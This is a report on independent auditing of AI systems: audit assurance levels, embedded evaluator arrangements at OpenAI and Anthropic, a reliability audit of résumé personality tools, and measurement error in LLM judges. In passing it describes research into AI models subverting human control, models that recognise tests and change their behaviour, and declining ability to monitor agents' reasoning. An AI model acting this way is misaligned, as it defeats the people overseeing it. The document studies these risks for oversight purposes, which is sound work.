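| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements; some staff | Abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; past incidents; staff across several functions | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
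| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring or collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

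At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's evaluations and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. This exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively lying.

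Much depends on that assumption about the sample. If staff skipped a required check in 10 of 1,000 decisions and the auditor reviews 50 at random, the auditor has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the 10.

AAL-3 is the lowest level at which an auditor can expect to catch most concealment, and from this level on someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, several teams with no shared dependencies would inspect sites without warning, test samples of hardware to destruction and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

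They considered AAL-1 achievable at once and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of 2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. For now they recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, as a near-term goal for the most advanced, AAL-2, which a company determined to commit fraud could still defeat.

The levels are based on expert judgement and on practice in older industries such as financial auditing. To find out whether auditors at AAL-2 detect cherry-picking, someone would have to plant cherry-picked results in a company's files and see how many audit teams noticed. Until someone does this, the levels are more useful for describing what an auditor has assumed than for estimating how often the auditor is right.

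Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since a leak could expose model weights to criminals or research secrets to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting this information with methods that companies already use in mergers, such as secure rooms and small teams bound by confidentiality agreements. If a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditing standards provide.

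### The terms evaluators have worked under

In practice, developers have mostly set the terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate a model called Astra before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

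The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went deeper but was also short. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, first had two days at OpenAI's offices, then two later visits that brought the total to six days. Their access to the records was of limited use because they didn't have time to read them all. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

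### Laws and voluntary commitments

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators will lack bargaining power until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Illinois has moved in that direction with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that CNBC (2026) describes as a framework for independent verification organisations (SB 813) and a state registry of AI auditors (AB 1405).

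An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check developers against public safety criteria. The developer chooses one of the licensed firms and pays it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, uses the same model. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised the model, helped draft the bill.

The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, NPR reports. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk, but they choose the evaluators themselves. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

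The White House accord of September 2026 is looser still. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor, and CNBC noted that questions about funding, access and reporting remained unanswered.

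### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day and spoke of "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, including watching models during training and talking directly to staff. Anthropic is paying for the work itself but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

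On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". It said frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses, so it appears to fail the second condition. The letter would still allow a developer to pay its evaluator a fixed fee, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has much the same incentive to report favorable findings as one paid a bonus for them.

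OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Their terms differ.

Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides every request for further access. OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and desks, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment. Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The full version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

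The last restriction matters most for the argument about organisations. The public has no other way to examine internal models, and only the committee will learn what Transluce found about them. To its credit, Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It also says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions about models subverting human control: whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may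 publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work.

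Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concluded that an assessment on such terms is not independent.

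OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz also credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators without being forced to. Political pressure may have had some effect, though, because OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

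Transluce's six weeks are closest to AAL-1, with a few kinds of access that belong to AAL-2. Apollo's four months and its access to training records are closer to AAL-2. Neither has the authority to examine whatever it likes, which Brundage and colleagues require for AAL-3, so neither could rule out deliberate concealment. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, which is one of seven principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible when publication would show attackers a weakness, but an open-ended one would let a developer postpone bad news until after a release.

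### Small evaluators and their dependence on developers

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The $71 million would pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits at $1 million or a little more each, so skilled people are probably scarcer than money. The developers have thousands of employees and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

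An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on AI companies in other ways. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", in NPR's lightly edited quotation. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Personal ties matter too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

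METR has published unwelcome findings despite these pressures. It took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, which made the scale of the attack public. In November it published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, and NPR reports that this alarmed many people in the field. The two reports are encouraging, but outsiders cannot count the findings an evaluator softened or the questions it decided not to ask.

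### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, made their case in public. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

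Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the dismissals signalled to everyone still at the company that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with external researchers and warning that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

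OpenAI gives a different account. On 9 October its research leaders stated that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also agreed with the letter that being able to monitor advanced models is important, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

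Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the researchers cannot prove OpenAI's motive and OpenAI has not described what the researchers did. One of Korbak's fears, that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, has not come true so far. OpenAI included METR among the assessors it named five weeks later.

The dispute can still affect audits, whoever is right. An employee who is unsure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed tends to say less, and the evaluator will not know what the employee left out. This is why Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers. An approved list of contacts gives employees a clear rule, but it also lets the company decide who the evaluator hears from.

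### Scholl's objection to competing auditors

Licensing is supposed to keep evaluators from depending on the developers they evaluate. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under his proposal, the government sets the outcomes that developers must achieve, and licensed verifiers compete to find good ways of measuring them. Developers join voluntarily in return for partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients fall short of the standard.

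Scholl, an independent policy analyst, calls this idea "catastrophically flawed" in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, and compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government certified the agencies, as it would certify Freedman's verifiers. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, whereas the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

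Scholl doubts that reputation would discipline auditors either. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Customers may not demand strict audits either. The buyer of a building wants it to meet the fire code because she would lose it in a fire, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it. Some buyers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because that developer would put more effort into features. So verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost.

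The small number of frontier developers would make a verifier more dependent on each client. A verifier with five clients paying equal fees loses a fifth of its income when one leaves.

Freedman's main reply is that a lenient verifier could lose its licence, but whether that threat works depends on how soon someone notices the leniency. Suppose leniency brings a verifier an extra $3 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. If nobody notices until a disaster ten years later, the verifier has already collected $30 million. A 30 per cent chance of then losing the licence has an expected cost of only $15 million, so leniency pays. If a regulator instead rechecks some audits every year, with a 10 per cent chance of catching the verifier and revoking its licence, leniency has an expected cost of $5 million a year and no longer pays. To avoid repeating the mistake of the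 rating agencies, a licensing law needs a budget for rechecking audits.

In an earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, verifiers could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client. Scholl points out that Fathom's proposal lacks this power, so a verifier's only real sanction would be to drop the client and lose the revenue. But even a verifier with this power would hesitate to penalize a client that could move to a competitor.

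A regulator could stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier by assigning verifiers at random. Reformers suggested the same for credit ratings, but Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods. This objection seems too strong, because verifiers would compete on accuracy if the regulator gave more assignments to those whose earlier audits it had rechecked and found accurate. Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards, including standard contract terms, a waiting period before staff can move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. All of these need a public body with its own technical expertise, which is one of the things licensed private verifiers were meant to make unnecessary.

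Scholl also rejects Freedman's hope that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from politics. He notes that vaccines are still politically disputed even though they are safe. His warning against promising too much is fair, but it applies equally to a government inspector.

### The wrong test in independent hands

In the ten-model example, the mediocre test beat a perfect one because it at least responded to danger. A test that measures something else might catch none of the ten, however freely the auditor could use it. An auditor with her own funding, full access and no fear of the developer could still choose the racism questionnaire that Jung and colleagues studied. Models that scored lower on that questionnaire tended to steer users by race more strongly.

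Embedded evaluators face the same difficulty with harder constructs. Apollo's staff have to decide what counts as subversion in a training record, and two careful readers may disagree. Models that recognise a test and change their behaviour add to the problem. Internal records can help, because they show how models behaved when nobody was running an evaluation. But the auditor still has to show that she is counting the behaviour she reports.

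## Can an outside audit reject a system for being unreliable?

An outsider with no access to a system's internals can still have it score the same person twice. If the two scores disagree badly enough, that alone seems to justify rejecting the system, because a score that is mostly noise cannot predict anything well. If this argument holds, anyone with an ordinary customer account can use psychometrics to reject a product that its vendor refuses to explain. Rhea and colleagues tried this approach on Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that infer job applicants' personalities from résumés and social media profiles. The fullest account is the journal version, *An audit framework to test the validity of personality*, from September 2022.

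### What the vendors assume

The method has eight steps. The auditors describe how employers use the system, write down its vendor's assumptions, and decide which facets of measurement to vary. They then collect material from real people, prepare altered versions of it, choose measures of stability, run everything through the system, and calculate the results.

Employers use Humantic AI and Crystal to rank candidates by comparing each one with an ideal candidate or, in Crystal's case, with a job description. The comparison uses DiSC, a personality test with four traits: Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness. Humantic AI calls Conscientiousness "Calculativeness" and also scores the Big Five. The DiSC website describes DiSC scores as "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic AI claimed to be 80 to 100 per cent accurate. Crystal claimed 80 per cent, based on comparisons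 with verified profiles and on its users' ratings and endorsements. Neither company published its validation method or detailed results.

The researchers identified three assumptions that employers have to accept when they rank people this way, and matched each to a type of reliability that an outsider can check. The file format and anything else irrelevant to the job should not affect the score (parallel-forms reliability). A résumé and a LinkedIn profile should give the same person the same score (cross-situational consistency). The score should not depend on when the tool produced it (test-retest reliability).

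### How the researchers ran the audit

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. Of these, 89 supplied résumés, 92 LinkedIn addresses and 32 Twitter handles. They saved the résumés in several formats and made one set with a LinkedIn address added. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers ran the material through both tools, spending about $3,000 on subscriptions.

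After a week, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay neutral, giving up a possible look at the company's data and model. They had no reason to think the company changed its product in response, but could not rule it out.

The researchers measured two main kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is whether applicants stay in the same order, which they measured with Spearman's correlation, a comparison of ranks. Locational stability is whether scores overall stay at the same level. If a tool added two points to everyone's Extraversion whenever it read a LinkedIn profile, applicants would be in the same order whichever source it used, but an applicant scored from LinkedIn would rank above a similar one scored from a résumé. The researchers checked for such shifts with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For Humantic AI they counted 99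 tests, about five of which would fall below the usual 0.05 level by chance, so they also applied stricter cut-offs.

They used Nunnally and Bernstein's thresholds of 0.90 and, preferably, 0.95 for rank order. Suppose an employer scores two randomly chosen applicants twice. If scores follow a bell curve, the applicants will change places about 14 per cent of the time when the correlation between the runs is 0.90, and about 10 per cent of the time when it is 0.95. Neither value is a natural cutoff, so the choice of threshold is a judgement about how often an employer may reverse two people for no good reason.

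### Where the tools passed and failed

The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the traits each tool scores.

| What changed | Type of reliability | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | Parallel forms | 0.822–0.918 | 0.982–0.998 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Parallel forms and cross-situational | Not tested | 0.077–0.688 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Cross-situational | 0.233–0.526 | 0.090–0.394 |
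| Same résumé, scored again at once | Test-retest | 1.000 | Above 0.999 |
| Same résumé, 31 days later | Test-retest | 1.000 | 0.962–0.998 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7–10 months later | Test-retest | 0.531–0.868 | 0.225–0.768 |

Crystal failed the file-format test for two traits, Dominance (0.822) and Influence (0.826). On Steadiness, nobody scored between 40 and 50. Two people scored about 30 with plain-text résumés and about 60 with PDFs, and two others' scores shifted in the opposite direction.

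Changing the file format barely affected Humantic AI's scores, but adding a LinkedIn address changed them drastically. The researchers found that when a document contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address, the tool imported the LinkedIn profile and attached it permanently to the email address. A PDF that was blank except for that email address then received the same personality profile. In one case the tool attached a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference. An employer would want to know this. But the tool was consistently scoring a different document from the one the employer had submitted, so this isn't the random error that classical test theory describes.

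Humantic AI's scores also shifted as a whole between sources. From résumés to LinkedIn profiles, the median Extraversion score rose from 4.06 to 6.44 out of 10, while the median Dominance score fell from 6.85 to 4.85. The researchers reported no significant shift for Crystal, but their table lists a p-value of 0.0012 for Influence between résumés and LinkedIn profiles, below their strictest cut-off of 0.0025.

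One of Humantic AI's recorded failures is trivial. The researchers' summary marks it as unstable over 31 days because of a statistically significant change in Openness, whose median fell from 6.15 to 6.13. Every correlation was above 0.95, and no employer would notice a difference of 0.02 points. An auditor should therefore check the size of a significant shift before rejecting a tool for it.

### What the low correlations rule out

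Rhea and colleagues concluded that the tools "cannot be considered valid instruments in high-stakes decisions". The square-root ceiling appears to support them. If a résumé and a LinkedIn profile are parallel forms of one test, the reliability of Crystal's Dominance score is 0.233, and its correlation with job performance cannot exceed

√0.233 ≈ 0.48

This is approximate, because the formula applies to ordinary correlations and the audit reports rank correlations. It is also a weak constraint, because a personality score that correlated at 0.48 with job performance would be unusually good. The researchers cite a review that calls the validity of such measures "often disappointingly low". *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports on a tool with an average test-retest reliability of 0.72, well below 0.90. Its scores still correlated at 0.24 with outcomes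 across five organisational samples, which is half the 0.48 ceiling. Crystal's worst file-format result gives a ceiling of about 0.91, which is almost no constraint.

The case for rejection therefore depends on the 0.90 threshold, which protects individual applicants. A tool with a validity of 0.24 may slightly improve the average hire for an employer who screens thousands of people, even though chance decides much of what happens to each applicant. Crystal's Dominance score falls far short of the threshold. Its scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles correlate at 0.233, so switching from one source to the other would reverse the ranking of two applicants about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated.

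Even the ceiling of 0.48 holds only if the two documents share the same true score and have equally large, unrelated errors. Without the first two conditions, the correlation between them depends on three quantities:

corr(X₁, X₂) = corr(T₁, T₂) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If both documents reflect the same trait, but the résumé score has a reliability of 0.90 and the LinkedIn score only 0.06, the two scores would correlate at 0.23. The résumé score could then correlate with job performance at up to 0.95, and the LinkedIn score at up to 0.24. The scores would also correlate at about 0.23 if both had a reliability of 0.95 but measured attributes that correlated at only about 0.25. In that case, each might predict job performance because of the different attribute it measures. Without assumptions about true scores and errors, two scores that correlate at 0.233 can both correlate with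 performance at up to √((1 + 0.233)/2), or about 0.79.

An outsider who sees only the 0.233 cannot tell these cases apart. But in every case, at least one of the two scores measures Dominance poorly, so the vendor is wrong to present them as the same thing.

### Other explanations for the results

A defender of the tools could say that résumé and LinkedIn scores should differ because the documents differ in content. Both may also reveal little about personality. *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles* found that a profile improved people's inferences about its owner's extraversion and self-presentation, but the correlations were only 0.24 to 0.29.

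Rhea and colleagues reply that the vendors treat the inputs as interchangeable. Both tools let an employer rank a candidate scored from a résumé against one scored from LinkedIn, and Humantic AI's website lists a résumé, a LinkedIn profile or simple text as acceptable inputs. This reply is enough to reject the claim that scores are comparable across sources, but it has less force against an employer who scores everyone from the same kind of document. Humantic AI's rank correlations stayed above 0.95 over a month on PDF résumés without LinkedIn addresses, and Crystal's scores did not change at all on plain-text résumés. The audit gives no grounds for rejecting either tool as unreliable when employers use it with that restriction.

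Timing is a more serious problem for some of the comparisons. Crystal scored the PDF résumés between late November 2020 and mid-January 2021, and the plain-text versions around 1 April. The researchers ruled out time as a cause because Crystal's scores for the text résumés stayed identical through April. But an update to Crystal in February could explain both the difference between formats and the stable scores in April. Crystal's scores may therefore have been inconsistent over time rather than across file formats. That would still matter to an employer who keeps old scores, but it would not justify telling applicants to avoid PDFs.

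Crystal scored the résumés and LinkedIn profiles on the same day, so that comparison is the cleanest in the audit. Humantic AI scored them two to four months apart, according to the run dates. The researchers also compared the profiles with the participants' original résumés, which Humantic AI had scored at the same time. Only 27 of those 84 résumés contained no LinkedIn address, and their scores had correlations with the profile scores ranging from −0.310 to 0.297. The sample is small, but a delay cannot explain the result.

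The article is inconsistent about the timing of its test of adding a LinkedIn address. Its main text puts the two sets of résumés about four months apart, but its list of runs and an appendix put them about two weeks apart. The shorter gap would strengthen the finding, since Humantic AI's scores hardly changed over 31 days.

The low correlations between LinkedIn scores taken seven to ten months apart are harder to interpret. Students update their profiles when they finish a degree or start a job, so a tool's scores may change even if it calculates them correctly. But adults' personalities usually change much less than these scores did in that time, and neither vendor told employers when a score expires.

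The participants were technical graduate students at one university, who may be more alike than applicants in general, and that would lower every correlation. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.90 in the wider population, with a variance of 90 from true scores and 10 from error. If the students' true scores had half that variance, the reliability would be 45/55, or 0.82, about the same as Crystal's across file formats. For the reliability to fall to 0.233, their true scores would need only a thirtieth of the wider population's variance, which is implausible. Chance doesn't explain the low correlation either, since with 86 people its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.42. Rhea and colleagues had also chosen similar people on purpose, because people who apply for the same job tend to be similar.

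### Stable scores that measure nothing

An audit can refute a claim that scores are valid by showing that they are unstable, but stable scores can still be invalid. For example, a program that scored Dominance by counting the letters in an applicant's surname would get a correlation of 1.00 on every comparison in the table, as long as the name appeared in each document.

Humantic AI's Twitter results come close to this. Its scores for 21 accounts did not change at all over seven to nine months. Among the 18 people with both Twitter and LinkedIn scores, the correlations between the two sources ranged from −0.433 to 0.020. Eighteen people are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely, but nothing in the results suggests that the Twitter and LinkedIn scores measured the same traits.

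Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, asked three small language models to rate 72 students as high or low on each Big Five trait from their résumés, and compared the ratings with the students' own questionnaire answers. They then had a fourth model rewrite each résumé for a particular job and repeated the ratings. One model, gpt-oss-20B, rated every student high on conscientiousness both times, so its ratings were perfectly consistent. They matched the questionnaire results for 38 of the 72 students, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was exactly zero.

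Because this model always gave the same score, an auditor who reported only the percentage of unchanged ratings would have given it a perfect result. Trying to calculate a correlation would have exposed the fault, since a correlation is undefined when every score is the same. The study measured accuracy against self-reports and tested models much smaller than the leading ones, so its accuracy figures may not apply to commercial tools.

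*Reliability Evidence for AI-Based Scores in Organizational Contexts* (2025) applies lessons from psychometrics to scores for constructs, such as social effectiveness, and to scores for predicted events, such as the probability that an employee will leave. An employer can eventually check a prediction about leaving against who left, but no comparable event shows whether an applicant is high in Dominance. An auditor of a personality score therefore has to rely more on evidence such as reliability.

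Rhea and colleagues could not say how many applicants would have lost an interview because of the tools' instability. They did not use the tools' match or job-fit scores, because they did not know how employers define an ideal candidate or where employers set the cut-off.

The researchers audited versions from 2020 and 2021. Neither vendor disclosed when it updated its models, so the results are not evidence about what Humantic AI or Crystal sells now. The researchers published their code and anonymised data, so another outsider could run the same comparisons on the current versions. Scoring every version of a résumé on the same day would remove the main doubt about Crystal's file-format result.

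## Would a second audit reach the same result?

An outsider who reran the audit of Crystal and Humantic AI and got different correlations would not know whether the tools or the audit had changed. To tell, they would need to know how much an audit's result varies when the system stays the same. Every audit depends on choices that a second competent auditor could make differently, including the questions, the prompt wording, the number of runs, the grader, the software that connects the model to the test, and the rule that turns answers into scores.

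### Splitting the error by its source

Classical test theory puts all error into one term, which can show that a score is noisy but not what to fix. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates the error by source and calls the sources facets. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) describes the theory's two stages. In a generalizability study, the tester varies the facets, for instance by having several raters score the same items, and estimates how much variance each contributes. In a decision study, the tester uses those estimates to predict how reliable the average score would be with more items or raters.

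Suppose several AI judges each grade every model's answer to every question. The coefficient for comparing models is

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mj)/nⱼ + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼ)]

where nᵢ is the number of items and nⱼ the number of judges. The first variance, σ²(m), comes from real differences between models. The second, σ²(mi), arises because some models do better on some questions, and the third, σ²(mj), because some judges favour some models. The residual, σ²(e), is everything else, including variation from run to run.

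In an invented example, the variances are 4 for models, 6 for model by item, 2 for model by judge and 8 for the residual. With 50 items and one judge, the error variance is 6/50 + 2/1 + 8/50 = 2.28, so the coefficient is 4/(4 + 2.28), or 0.64. Increasing the number of items to 500 raises it only to 0.66. Keeping 50 items but using three judges raises it to 0.83, with 150 gradings per model instead of 500.

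Adding items does not correct for a single biased judge, because the formula does not divide the judge variance of 2 by the number of items. With one judge, the coefficient can never exceed 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Three judges with only ten items would reach 0.72.

The same variances show how large a gap between two models must be before an auditor can trust it. With 50 items and one judge, the gap must exceed 1.96 × √(2 × 2.28), or about 4.2 points, to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the models' true scores follow a bell curve, two models picked at random differ by only 2.3 points on average. Using 500 items lowers the threshold to 3.9 points, and using three judges lowers it to 2.5.

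This coefficient applies only to comparisons between models. A judge who marks every model harshly doesn't change their order, so the formula leaves out severity. Severity must be included when an audit holds one model to a fixed threshold. If the judges' severity had a variance of 3, the coefficient for 50 items and one judge would fall from 0.64 to 4/9.28, or 0.43, before accounting for how hard the questions were.

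### AI models as judges

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. Nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5. On two of the four question sets, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in scores. With a single judge, the coefficient for MT-Bench could not exceed 0.60 however many questions were used, and the limits for the other three sets ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. Adding a second judge was usually more efficient than adding questions. On AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

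Those ceilings are lower than they would be with better judges, because the panel included one that Anand had chosen for being weak and another that was out of date. With only the six current judges, three of the four sets had ceilings above 0.80, the conventional minimum, and the fourth, MT-Bench, reached 0.798. There is always a ceiling, but with good judges it may be high enough not to matter.

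The grading method mattered at least as much as the size of the panel. When Anand replaced a general instruction with MT-Bench's, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986, but it introduced a new error, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An auditor can cancel most of this error by showing each pair in both orders.

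Many published papers claim improvements too small for these designs to detect. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers, and the median was 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set. Some of the improvements may be real, but a study with one judge and the usual number of questions could not establish them.

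Judges were also the largest source of error in at least one safety test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed part of AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether chatbots' responses are safe. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four models. They rated 94 per cent of the responses safe and disagreed mainly about borderline refusals. Differences between judges, including how they reacted to particular items and prompts, accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Three judges are too few to show how judges in general differ, although the judges' share of the variance stayed between 68 and 83 per cent when Messing left out any one of them.

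The largest source of error depends on the test, so Messing recommends a small pilot before the main audit. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, about 80 per cent of the variance came from the choice of questions, so an auditor should add more questions. For the safety test, the pilot's estimates implied that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. A full design at 120 times the cost would have cut it by only another 5 per cent.

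Auditors often run the same judge twice instead, which is cheap but can mislead them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score both times. Its reliability was 1.000, but a terrible judge that repeated its scores would have had the same reliability. Anand traced perfect consistency to the software that passed requests to the judges. The software had stored their earlier replies and returned them in 99.8 per cent of the repeat runs, so the judges hadn't graded anything again in those runs.

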